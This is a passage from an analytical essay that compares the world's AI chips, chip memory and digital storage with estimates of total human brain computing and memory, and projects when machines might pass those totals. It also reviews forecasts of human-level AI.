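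Dean expected logic wafers to become a constraint later, slowing growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chip designs kept improving by the same 1.35-fold a year, annual output of computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.25 × 1.35). At that rate, it would grow tenfold in 4.4 years, only slightly faster than the five-year rule.

The slowdown may come a little later than Dean thought. If designs improve 1.35-fold a year, the area of AI chips has to grow 1.85-fold a year for sales to grow 2.5-fold. Dean put the growth of TSMC's advanced logic capacity at about 15% a year. At these rates, starting from a 12% share in 2025, AI would use about half of this capacity in 2028, four fifths in 2029 and more than all of it in 2030. TSMC could expand faster if customers paid for it, but it would have to start soon because a new factory takes years to build.

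Suppliers could still raise output sharply in 2026. Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, and because the newer ones are faster, the total computing power it shipped doubled. Buyers wanted even more, so demand is not limiting growth for now. The price of renting a GPU for an hour had risen about 30% by May, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

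AI might also design better chips. Dean expected this to raise the average 2027 chip's performance only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's for the same area, mostly through chips specialised for running models.

### Electricity and local opposition

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, which works out to 1.5 kilowatts per H100e. Newer chips need less power per H100e. If the 25 million H100e sold since the end of 2025 need 0.8 kilowatts each, as at the Abilene site, plus 20–50% for cooling and other overhead, they would take 24 to 30 gigawatts, bringing the total to roughly 55 gigawatts in December 2026.

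Data-center records give a similar figure. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. If they hold about 44% of the world's AI computing, the world total is 43 to 54 gigawatts, including overhead.

Large countries can supply this much power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China. Getting that much to one place is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site by power, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

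Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electric power has doubled every ten. At those rates, computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and electric power 2.3-fold, so computing per watt improves by about 43% a year. In Dean's forecast, computing per watt improves more slowly, by about 24% a year from 2023 to 2027.

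To match the middle human total in 2031, the fleet would need 92 times as much computing as in December 2026. That would take roughly 900 gigawatts if efficiency improved 43% a year, or 1,800 if it improved 24%. The United States generates about 600 gigawatts on average, going by the 5% figure, and China about 1,200. Building that much new generation in five years would take an effort far beyond anything now planned.

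Known construction plans imply slower growth than in the past two years. The capacity of the largest site would rise from 1.5 million H100e to 3.7 million by January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach that size. That is a growth rate of about 2.3-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold since 2024, though companies may have larger unannounced projects.

In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed AI data centers in their local area (AIAIAI.FYI, *AI data center map*). By August, 54% told the Pew Research Center that data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) cites a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that 13 states account for 70% of the US data-center capacity planned for 2028. Ten of those states were electing governors in November 2026, and nine candidates for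 governor wanted to pause new data centers.

Opposition will probably delay and move projects more than it reduces the world total. Companies can build in other states or abroad, as they already do in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's planned site in the Emirates would hold 2 million H100e by the start of 2028, more than any site in the world today. But moving takes time, and if capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay to the whole build-out would leave the world with about a third less computing than planned.

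### The power of eight billion brains

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.3 billion brains use about 166 gigawatts. The AI chips sold by December 2026 would use a third as much. With the middle brain estimate, they could perform only 1.1% as many operations per second as all those brains, which makes the brain about 30 times as efficient. The answer changes completely with the other estimates:

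| Brain estimate, operations per second | Power AI hardware needs for the same number | Compared with a brain's 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 10^13 | 6 watts | about a third |
| Middle, 10^15 | 600 watts | 30 times |
| High, 10^18 | 600 kilowatts | 30,000 times |

So nobody knows whether brains or chips do more operations per watt. The brain's 20 watts, often cited as proof of its efficiency, is proof only if the brain does a lot of computing, which is disputed. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the machines, because their power figure includes cooling and networking, while the brain's leaves out the heart, lungs and digestion that keep it running. But it also favors the machines by assuming that chips run at their peak speed.

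If the middle estimate is right, chips would close the gap in 10 to 16 years at the two rates of improvement above. With 2.5-fold growth in computing, AI hardware would use as much power as all human brains much sooner, in 2028, but would then have only about 5% of the middle estimate of total human computing capacity.

### Projections for 2027 and 2028

Dean's forecast covers several years that have passed, so it can be compared with the chips companies have bought. Epoch AI provides the counts up to 2025, and the 2026 figure is extrapolated from its data.

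| End of year | Dean's forecast of April 2025, H100e | Chips sold to date, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 45 million (early December) |
| 2027 | 100 million | |

Dean's figures in the first two rows were estimates for years that had already passed when he wrote. They are higher than Epoch AI's partly because Epoch AI's data start in 2022 and miss older chips. His figures for 2025 and 2026 were about 10% too low, a small error for a quantity that more than doubles every year. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in October 2027 and reach about 120 million by the end of that year. Under the five-year rule, it would reach only 74 million by then.

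His forecasts of cost and power were less accurate. He expected AI data centers to cost $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but spending is already near $1 trillion. He also expected them to need 29 gigawatts in 2026, about half of the 55 estimated here. Computing capacity is only slightly ahead of his forecast, so each H100e has apparently taken more money and electricity than he assumed.

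The forecasting site Metaculus had a much lower estimate of 64.8 million H100e, to which only three people had contributed (*What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?*, 2025). At the current pace, companies will pass that total in spring 2027.

On 29 July 2026, the New York Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, cited Epoch AI's count of about 20 million AI chips and projected that it would double roughly every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. That result follows if the count was 20 million in July 2026. But 20 million was the total at the end of 2025, and by mid-2026 the stock was about 31 million H100e. Growing at the same rate from 31 million, the stock would pass 200 million H100e around July 2028 and reach about 300 million by the end of that year.

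The projection could therefore hold even if growth slowed considerably. The stock has to grow only 2.1-fold a year to go from 45 million H100e in early December 2026 to 200 million at the end of 2028.

### If fast growth stops

If growth slows, capacity grows 2.5-fold a year until the fast period ends, then tenfold every five years until it matches the human total. For example, if the fast period lasts until the end of 2028, AI chips reach 6.0 × 10^23 operations per second by then. The middle human total of 8.3 × 10^24 is 14 times larger. Growing 14-fold at the slower rate takes about 5.7 years (5 × log₁₀ 14), so the crossing comes in late 2034.

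| End of 2.5-fold growth | AI chips sold by then, H100e | Crossing date, middle estimate | Crossing date, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 45 million | 2036 | 2051 |
| End of 2028 | 300 million | 2034 | 2049 |
| End of 2030 | 1.9 billion | 2032 | 2047 |
| Never | | 2031 | 2039 |

Each extra year of fast growth brings the date forward by about one year. With the middle estimate, a slowdown would therefore delay it by at most five years. A slowdown matters more with the high estimate, where fast growth would have to last until 2039 to give the earliest date. Spending that grew 70% a year would exceed today's entire world economy years before then.

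A reasonable central guess is that the fast growth will last until the end of 2028, give or take two years. Companies have arranged sites and financing that far ahead, but logic wafers, electricity and money all become scarce around 2030.

For later years, the five-year rule is close to what constant spending would produce. Companies would buy about 180 million H100e in 2028. If they then held spending at that level, each year's purchases would be 30–49% larger than the previous year's because chips keep improving. The hardware total would reach the middle estimate of the human total, 4.2 billion H100e, in 2034 or 2035, or a few months later after subtracting worn-out chips. If spending instead stopped growing at the end of 2026, the total would reach that level between 2036 and 2040.

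## How many bits can machines and human memories hold?

The world's digital storage devices can hold about 10^23 bits at the end of 2026. If each person retains about 10^9 bits from a lifetime of learning, the devices can hold some 12,000 times as much as everyone alive remembers, and their capacity had already passed the total in human memories by 1986. But judging by how finely synapses vary in size, the synapses in all human brains could hold roughly 40 to 400 times as much as the devices. Digital storage would reach that capacity between 2044 and 2055 if it grows 23% a year, or between 2034 and 2039 if it grows tenfold every five years.

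### The storage inventory, 1986 to 2014

Hilbert and López counted storage device by device, as they did computing, and measured it in optimally compressed bits. They treated every device as full, so their total is the amount people could have stored.

In their 2011 paper, Hilbert and López put the total for 2007 at 2.9 × 10^20 bytes, or about 2.3 × 10^21 bits, and its growth since 1986 at 23% a year. In 2012 Hilbert and López revised these figures to 3.09 × 10^20 bytes and 25% a year. Hilbert (2017), in *Information Quantity*, extended the series to 2014:

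| Year | Bytes | Bits | Growth per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^19 | |
| 1993 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 30% |
| 2000 | 5.4 × 10^19 | 4.3 × 10^20 | 19% |
| 2007 | 3.1 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 28% |
| 2014 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 47% |

The revised rate fits the data better, because total storage capacity grew 119-fold between 1986 and 2007, and growth of 23% a year would have increased it only 77-fold. At either rate, storage takes ten or eleven years to grow tenfold, about twice as long as general-purpose computing took in the same period.

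Less than 1% of the world's data storage capacity was digital in 1986. Vinyl records held 14% of the total and audio cassettes 12%, according to eWeek's *Global Data Storage Capacity Totals 295 Exabytes*. Digital media held 25% by 2000, overtook analog media in 2002 and reached 94% in 2007. Paper's share fell from 0.33% to 0.007% between 1986 and 2007, even though the amount of information on paper more than doubled.

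### Storage since 2014

Hilbert pieced together the 2014 figure of 4.6 zettabytes (4.6 × 10^21 bytes) from several sources, and it looks too high. The market research firm IDC (2020) put the world's installed storage at 6.8 zettabytes in 2020, up 16.6% from the year before. If storage had grown at that rate since 2014, the 2014 total would have been about 2.7 zettabytes.

Hilbert's total should also be the lower of the two, because he counts less capacity for a device filled with poorly compressed files, while IDC counts all its space. One possible reason for the mismatch is that he drew partly on older IDC reports about the "digital universe", which covered data people create and copy as well as data they keep.

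IDC's installed storage covers six kinds of media. According to IT-Online, IDC adds up the capacity that customers have put into service over several years and subtracts devices that have failed or been retired. IDC's most recent figures, in *Content Creation in the Age of Generative AI* (Wright, Burns and Ireland, 2025), are 11.2 zettabytes for 2025 and a forecast of 19.3 zettabytes for 2029, which is growth of 14.5% a year.

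The hard-drive maker Seagate paid for that white paper and has an interest in high forecasts. IDC's earlier forecasts were too high as well. In the first, IDC predicted that the world's total would reach 11.7 zettabytes in 2023, but it was still lower in 2025. In 2020 IDC expected growth of 17.8% a year, but its totals for 2020 and 2025 imply 10.6%, though it may have changed its method in between.

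The choice of growth rate hardly changes the current total. Growth of 14.5% from 2025 gives 12.9 zettabytes at the end of 2026, and 10.6% gives 12.4 zettabytes. Both are about 10^23 bits, or 1.5 terabytes per person.

Seagate produced 550 exabytes (5.5 × 10^20 bytes) of storage in 2024. For IDC's forecast to hold, the world total must rise by about 2,000 exabytes a year, not counting replacements for old devices. Seagate's output could supply about a quarter of that increase, which suggests that the forecast is at least the right order of magnitude.

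Spending is a worse guide to capacity. Yezhkova and Seminara (2026), also of IDC, report that the market for business storage systems grew 3.9% in 2025, 28.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and faster still in the next quarter. Buyers were replacing old equipment and preparing for AI, and some bought early because they expected prices to rise further. But component prices had already risen so much that customers paid more for less capacity. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029*, published a year earlier, had already described the growth of storage as marked by "uncertainty and restraint".

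### Why data created is so much larger

IDC also estimates how much data people and machines create in a year, counting copies as well as originals. Its figure for 2025 is 213.6 zettabytes, 19 times the capacity of all the world's storage. This is possible because most data disappears almost at once. Usually nobody saves the data from a video call, and a film streamed to a television passes through the television's memory a few seconds at a time.

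Data creation is growing faster than storage capacity. *AI Driven Mass-Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025) cites IDC figures that put the data created at less than 1 zettabyte in 2005 and 72 zettabytes in 2020, when data creation was about 11 times storage capacity. IDC expects it to be 27 times storage capacity by 2029.

Hilbert and López found a similar gap with a different measure. In 2007 people received 1.9 zettabytes through broadcasts, mostly television, and exchanged 65 exabytes by phone and internet. All the world's storage devices could have held 16% of that total, up from less than 1% of the equivalent total in 1986. Storage was catching up over that period. IDC's later figures show it falling behind, though they count different things.

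Using the amount of data created instead of storage capacity inflates comparisons with brains. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) divides the data created by 2024, which it puts at 1.75 to 2.0 × 10^23 bytes, by 10^15 bytes for the memory of one brain, and gets a ratio of about 10^8. Based on their storage capacity, the world's devices could hold closer to 10^7 brains' worth of memory.

### How much people remember

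The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated human memory in 1986 from what people can recall or recognise. (The energy limit on erasing bits is the work of a different Landauer, the physicist Rolf.) Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the method, which treats memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measures how much information gets through:

1. Landauer collected experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, short passages of music or nonsense syllables.
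2. The experimenters tested them minutes to days later. They often used true/false or multiple-choice questions, so even a vague memory improved the score.
3. In many cases another group took the test without having seen the material. The difference between the two groups' scores showed how much came from memory and how much from good guessing.
4. Landauer converted the result into bits and divided it by the time people had spent studying.

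The conversion in the last step needs a model of what a memory contains. Landauer imagined that the mind stores a random code for each picture. If a person has seen N pictures and each code has b bits, a new picture's code will match a stored one by accident with a probability of about N / 2^b. If someone has seen 1,000 pictures and wrongly recognises 10% of new ones, then 2^b is about 10,000 and each picture takes up 13.3 bits. Landauer's own figures were 10 to 14 bits per item.

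The answer was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Someone who learned at that rate for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years would store:

2 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 70 years = 2.9 × 10^9 bits

That is about 370 megabytes, less than a CD holds. After allowing for how fast people forget what they have learned, Landauer put the total lower, at about 10^9 bits.

Two bits per second is what remains after a person has discarded most of the input. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second, which is 30 bits per second at 1.2 bits per character, the size of well-compressed English. By Landauer's measure, the reader keeps about a fifteenth of that.

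Merkle considered the estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude. He pointed out that it excludes working memory, which holds things for a few seconds while a person uses them, and skills such as riding a bicycle. It also excludes whatever people need to understand the material. For example, a person must already know the language to remember a sentence in a few bits. Landauer stressed a related limit in the title of his 1988 reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

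### How much synapses could hold

Others start from the brain's hardware, as Hilbert and López did with machines. The mathematician John von Neumann added up all the nerve impulses of a lifetime and got 10^20 bits, which Merkle thought was almost certainly too high. A more common method multiplies the number of synapses by the bits each one can store, though for decades the number of bits per synapse was a guess.

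Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to measure it. They used an electron microscope to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 449 synapses. In a few places the same axon touched the same dendrite twice. The two synapses in such a pair have carried the same signals to the same cell, so if experience sets a synapse's strength, they should be equally strong.

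Nobody can read a synapse's strength from a picture, but strong synapses sit on large dendritic spines. Bartol and colleagues therefore compared spine volumes. In 17 pairs, ten from the block and seven from two other rats, the two spines were nearly the same size, with a typical variation of 8.3% around the pair's average. Spines on the whole ranged over a factor of 60. The number of sizes that an observer could tell apart follows from those two figures:

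- Two neighbouring sizes must differ by about 17% for an observer to tell which is larger 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception.
- The number of such steps in a sixtyfold range is ln 60 / ln 1.17, or about 26.
- Choosing one of 26 sizes takes log2 26 = 4.7 bits.

A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the result doesn't depend much on the threshold. The small number of pairs matters more. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 17 randomly chosen pairs would match this well only once in 5,000 tries, so the match is very unlikely to be luck, but 17 pairs are too few to measure the variation precisely.

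Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the block with a different method. They sorted its 288 complete spines into size classes as wide as the variation within pairs, which they now put at 12%, and counted the spines in each. They found 24 classes, give or take about 5. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse would store log2 24 = 4.59 bits. Some classes contain more spines than others, which makes a synapse's size partly predictable and lowers the figure to 4.1 bits, give or take about 0.4.

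The result from Samavat and colleagues is slightly below the 2015 figure and four to five times the one bit per synapse that they say many people had assumed. The Salk Institute, where several of them work, made the larger claim in *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) that the brain can store ten times more information than scientists had thought.

With 4.7 bits per synapse and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, one brain could hold 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 60 to 600 terabytes. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) gets 2.8 × 10^15 bits by assuming 7,000 synapses for each of 86 billion neurons. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* mistakes the 4.7 bits for 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be only 2.2 bits, but the error doesn't affect its estimate because it rounds one brain's memory to 10^15 bytes.

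All of these totals apply a measurement from one part of a rat's hippocampus to the entire human brain. Spines on paired synapses also match closely in the mouse cortex, so the precision may be widespread. But most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and nobody has shown that its synapses have 26 sizes.

### Reasons for a higher or lower figure

Wiring can store information too, because a brain can form a synapse in one place or another. *Cellular computation and cognition* gives a theoretical maximum of 10^20 bits, the size of a table with one bit for whether each of 10^10 cortical neurons connects to each of the others. Nearly all the entries would be "no connection", so compression would remove most of the table's bits. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an ideal code would need about 18 to 21 bits to record the position of each. Machine storage is counted in compressed bits, and counting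 wiring the same way would make the total for synapses about five times larger.

Even that is generous, since much of the wiring follows a plan that all humans share, and experience can't change it freely. *Cellular computation and cognition* also considers a brain in which each of the 10^10 neurons can make or break contact with only ten others. The wiring would then store 10^11 bits, which adds very little to what the synapse sizes hold.

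Estimates of the brain's storage capacity are lower when they count only the information it can retrieve. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* distinguishes the information an ideal observer could read by inspecting every synapse from the information a network can store and reliably retrieve through its own signals. The brain has no such observer, and a single spike reveals little about a synapse's strength because it may release no neurotransmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculated that, for the same reason, a synapse must average over many spikes to set its size to within 8.3%. A synapse that responds to one spike in ten would need about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second.

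Brains probably also store much of their information more than once. In a matching pair, for example, two synapses of the same size on the same dendrite hold 4.7 bits between them rather than 9.4, because the size of one predicts the size of the other. Such pairs are rare, but subtler kinds of redundancy may be common.

The physical estimate is still about 500,000 to 5 million times Landauer's. To fill even the low end of that range in 70 years, a person would have to store 320,000 bits every waking second, the data rate of a high-quality MP3 file, and never forget any. No memory experiment suggests that people come close to this. Part of the difference must be knowledge that Landauer's tests didn't measure, such as how to see, walk and speak, and part is presumably spare capacity or backup, but nobody knows how large each part is.

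The synapse figure is the closer match to installed storage, since both describe what the hardware could hold. Landauer's figure is better for estimating how much storage it would take to keep everything people have consciously learned.

### The human total for memory

*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) uses an estimate between the other two, 10^12 bytes per brain. It calculates that digital storage had roughly matched human memory by 2014, when there were 5 × 10^21 bytes of storage for 7.2 billion people. That is 0.7 × 10^12 bytes each. By IDC's lower totals, digital storage matched human memory in about 2022.

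Multiplying each estimate by 8.3 billion people gives:

| Estimate | Bits per person | Human total, bits | World storage at the end of 2026, compared with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people remember (Landauer) | 10^9 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 12,000 times |
| Gillings and colleagues | 8 × 10^12 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 1.6 times |
| Synapse sizes, 10^14 synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 2.6% |
| Synapse sizes, 10^15 synapses | 4.7 × 10^15 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 0.26% |

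In 1986 the world had about 5 billion people, who by Landauer's estimate remembered 5 × 10^18 bits in total. The world's records, tapes, books and disks could hold four times as much. Digital devices made up less than 1% of that storage capacity, so they alone could hold less than people remembered. By 2000 they made up a quarter of storage capacity and had already passed the human total, probably in the early or mid-1990s.

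The same crossing-date formula that works for computing also works for storage. The table takes the totals for 2007 and 2014 as mid-year figures:

| Starting point | Growth | Crossing date with 10^14 synapses | Crossing date with 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of 2007 | 23% a year | 2043 | 2054 |
| Inventory of 2007 | tenfold in five years | 2023 | 2028 |
| Hilbert's total for 2014 | 23% a year | 2037 | 2048 |
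| Hilbert's total for 2014 | tenfold in five years | 2024 | 2029 |
| IDC's total, extended to the end of 2026 | 14.5% a year | 2053 | 2070 |
| IDC's total, extended to the end of 2026 | 23% a year | 2044 | 2055 |
| IDC's total, extended to the end of 2026 | tenfold in five years | 2034 | 2039 |

Two of the dates, both calculated by assuming tenfold growth every five years, have already passed. Storage as a whole hasn't grown that fast in any period with reliable figures. That rate comes from computing, and the storage dates based on it depend on a large change in the industry.

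Storage grew about 21% a year on average from the 2007 inventory to the end of 2026, close to the 23% rate, so the crossing dates from those two starting points are only a year apart. But growth was faster early in that period. IDC's recent figures imply a rate of 10–15%, so 2053 to 2070 is the better forecast unless AI companies start buying much more storage.

Storage grows more slowly than computing, so an error in the human total shifts the date when machines pass it by more years. A tenfold error shifts the date by 11 years if storage grows 23% a year and by 17 years if it grows 14.5%. Including the wiring could multiply the human total by five, which would delay the date by 8 years at the faster rate and 12 at the slower one.

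Machines would appear to pass human memory about 24 years earlier if the comparison used data created each year instead of storage capacity. The smaller synapse total, 3.9 × 10^24 bits, is about 490 zettabytes, and IDC expects the world to create 527 zettabytes of data in 2029. At 14.5% annual growth, storage capacity would not reach 490 zettabytes until 2053.

Gillings and colleagues also compared digital storage with DNA. The genomes of all 7.2 billion people would have fitted into 10^19 bytes, about a five-hundredth of the digital storage of 2014. All the DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. They expected digital storage to match that in about 110 years, which would require growth of 38% a year. At IDC's rate of 14.5%, it would take more than 250 years. The amount of DNA is a different measure from memory capacity, because a person's genome doesn't record what that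 person has learned, and nearly all the DNA in a body consists of copies of one genome.

### The memory on AI chips

A running AI model can quickly use only a small part of the world's storage. It reads its parameters repeatedly as it runs, so they need to be in the chip's high-bandwidth memory. An H100 chip can read all 80 gigabytes of this memory in about a fortieth of a second, while reading a full 20-terabyte hard drive takes most of a day.

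Epoch AI has estimated the combined speed of the memory shipped with AI chips, but not its capacity. The speed is 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, equal to that of 20 to 22 million H100s. That is close to the 20 million H100e that companies had bought by the end of 2025, so it seems reasonable to assume that one H100e comes with about as much memory as one H100. The 45 million H100e of December 2026 would then have 3.6 × 10^18 bytes of memory, or 2.9 × 10^19 bits. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, and if the average is closer to the H200's, the total is about 5 × 10^19 bits.

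The combined memory of AI chips is less than a thousandth of the world's storage, but it already exceeds the human total based on Landauer's estimate. The chips hold more than 400 megabytes for every person alive, compared with Landauer's 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, per person. They passed the human total in the summer of 2025, when companies had bought about 13 million H100e.

The synapse totals are 130,000 to 1.3 million times the chips' memory. If that memory grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power do, it would reach the lower total in 2039 and the higher one in 2042. If it grew tenfold every five years, it would reach them in 2052 and 2057.

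The earlier dates are hard to believe. If the total memory of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the capacity of the world's storage devices kept growing 14.5% a year, the chips would have more memory than all those devices by about 2037. High-bandwidth memory costs far more per byte than a hard drive and is already scarce, so growth in the chips' memory will almost certainly slow well before then.

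The memory on AI chips also holds a lot of duplicate information, because companies load the same model onto thousands of chips to serve many users at once. One model with a trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. That is 8,000 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, and less than 2% of the lower synapse estimate for one brain.

If the synapse estimates are right, machines are therefore much further behind brains in fast memory than in computing. One H100 can do as much computing as the middle estimate for a brain, but storing the sizes of that brain's synapses would take the memory of 700 to 7,000 H100s.

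## Would passing the human total mean that AI surpasses people?

Matching the human total would not by itself make AI better than people, and AI can beat people at particular tasks with far less hardware. AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in September 2026, when the world's AI chips together had about 1% of the middle estimate of the human total. Hardware totals are more useful for working out how many copies of a model could run at once. In December 2026, the world's newer AI chips could run roughly 40 million to 2 billion copies of a good open model, depending mainly on how much text each copy reads.

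### Why the amount of hardware matters

Once software can do a person's job, hardware determines how many copies of it can work at the same time. *Counting AGIs*, an essay from 2024, estimates their number much as AI Impacts did for human minds, by dividing the available computing by what one AGI would need. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people do.)

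The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The essay compares adding 100 million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to doubling that workforce. If one AGI needed as much computing as the middle estimate for a human brain, the AI chips of December 2026 could run 90 million AGIs. The effects on the economy would be enormous long before the number of AGIs matched the world's 8.3 billion people, so nothing special happens at that point.

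Researchers also use brain estimates to forecast when such software will exist. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, drawing on Carlsmith's work there. She did not compare the world's chips with all human brains. She asked when a developer could afford to train one sufficiently capable system:

1. Start from the brain and estimate how large a neural network would have to be to match it.
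2. Estimate how many examples the network would need to learn from. This depends on whether each example covers seconds of work or years.
3. Combine the two to get the total computation for training. Cotra averaged several such estimates, or "anchors", including one based on all the computing that animal brains did over the course of evolution.
4. Project when cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms would bring that much computation within reach.

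Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Biological Anchors*.

Cotra focused on training because it takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train. A computer as fast as a brain could therefore be fast enough to run human-level software but much too slow to train it.

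### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to predict when AI will match people by comparing the computing capacity of machines and brains. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues this through imagined debates with Moravec and Open Philanthropy, and his main example is energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use operations just as differently, and that comparing operations seems more sensible only because people know so little about how either one turns operations into intelligence.

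In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. A graph of hardware capacity shows only the first of these.

He also gives reasons to think that a machine could match a person with fewer operations than a brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second so, by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, anything the brain does in the time it takes to perceive something can involve no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing vast numbers of steps in parallel. A fast chip can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine generally can't speed up a long sequence in which each step depends on the last. Some jobs that take a great deal of brain activity should therefore take a chip few operations.

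The history of such forecasts also supports him. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI in about 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec reasonably replies that evolution produced the brain by blind trial and error, so engineers with as much computing power ought to be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that by this logic supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

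Cotra allowed for growing knowledge in her forecast by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that new ideas do more than reduce the computing that old methods need. He argued that her assumption implied researchers could have matched the AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times as much computing, which he found absurd.

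By 2026 there was enough evidence to check both positions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra got spending and chip prices roughly right, and that AI has improved mainly through more computing, without the change of approach that Yudkowsky expected. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient. Effective computing, which is hardware multiplied by software efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of almost 700.

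Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of her forecast. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years. But progress on an old, fairly easy task had slowed by then, and the most advanced AI still had much more room to improve.

Someone who reran a later version of Cotra's model with the measured growth rates got a date of 2030 for human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten counts this in favour of her method, but it supports the method less than it seems to, because human-level AI hasn't arrived yet and the main reason to trust the 2030 date is that many forecasters already believe something similar. Yudkowsky was right that a mistake about software could move the date by decades, and he also seems right to have expected an earlier date than Cotra did.

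However, her method doesn't support treating the human total as a milestone. It depends on the computation used to train one system, which a single company can buy, and not on how many people are alive.

### A mathematical proof at 1% of the human total

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize since 2000. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. They worked about 880,000 hours in total, as many as a mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would work in 440 years.

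Even if each agent had 100 H100s to itself, far more than an agent normally needs, the run would have used a million H100s. That is only 0.02% of the middle estimate of the human total.

Training the model took additional computing. But OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and training used about half of the company's computing that year. If OpenAI's fleet quadrupled again in 2026, its capacity would still be less than 0.2% of the middle human total.

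Under the low brain estimate, AI chips passed the human total in the autumn of 2026, at almost the same time as the proof. This is a coincidence, since a million H100s would have been only about 2% of even that low total.

Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a head start, but they still completed a proof that no person had published.

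AI has also contributed to other mathematical research. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so success there is weaker evidence of what AI can do in work such as nursing or running a company.

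### Most brain activity isn't work

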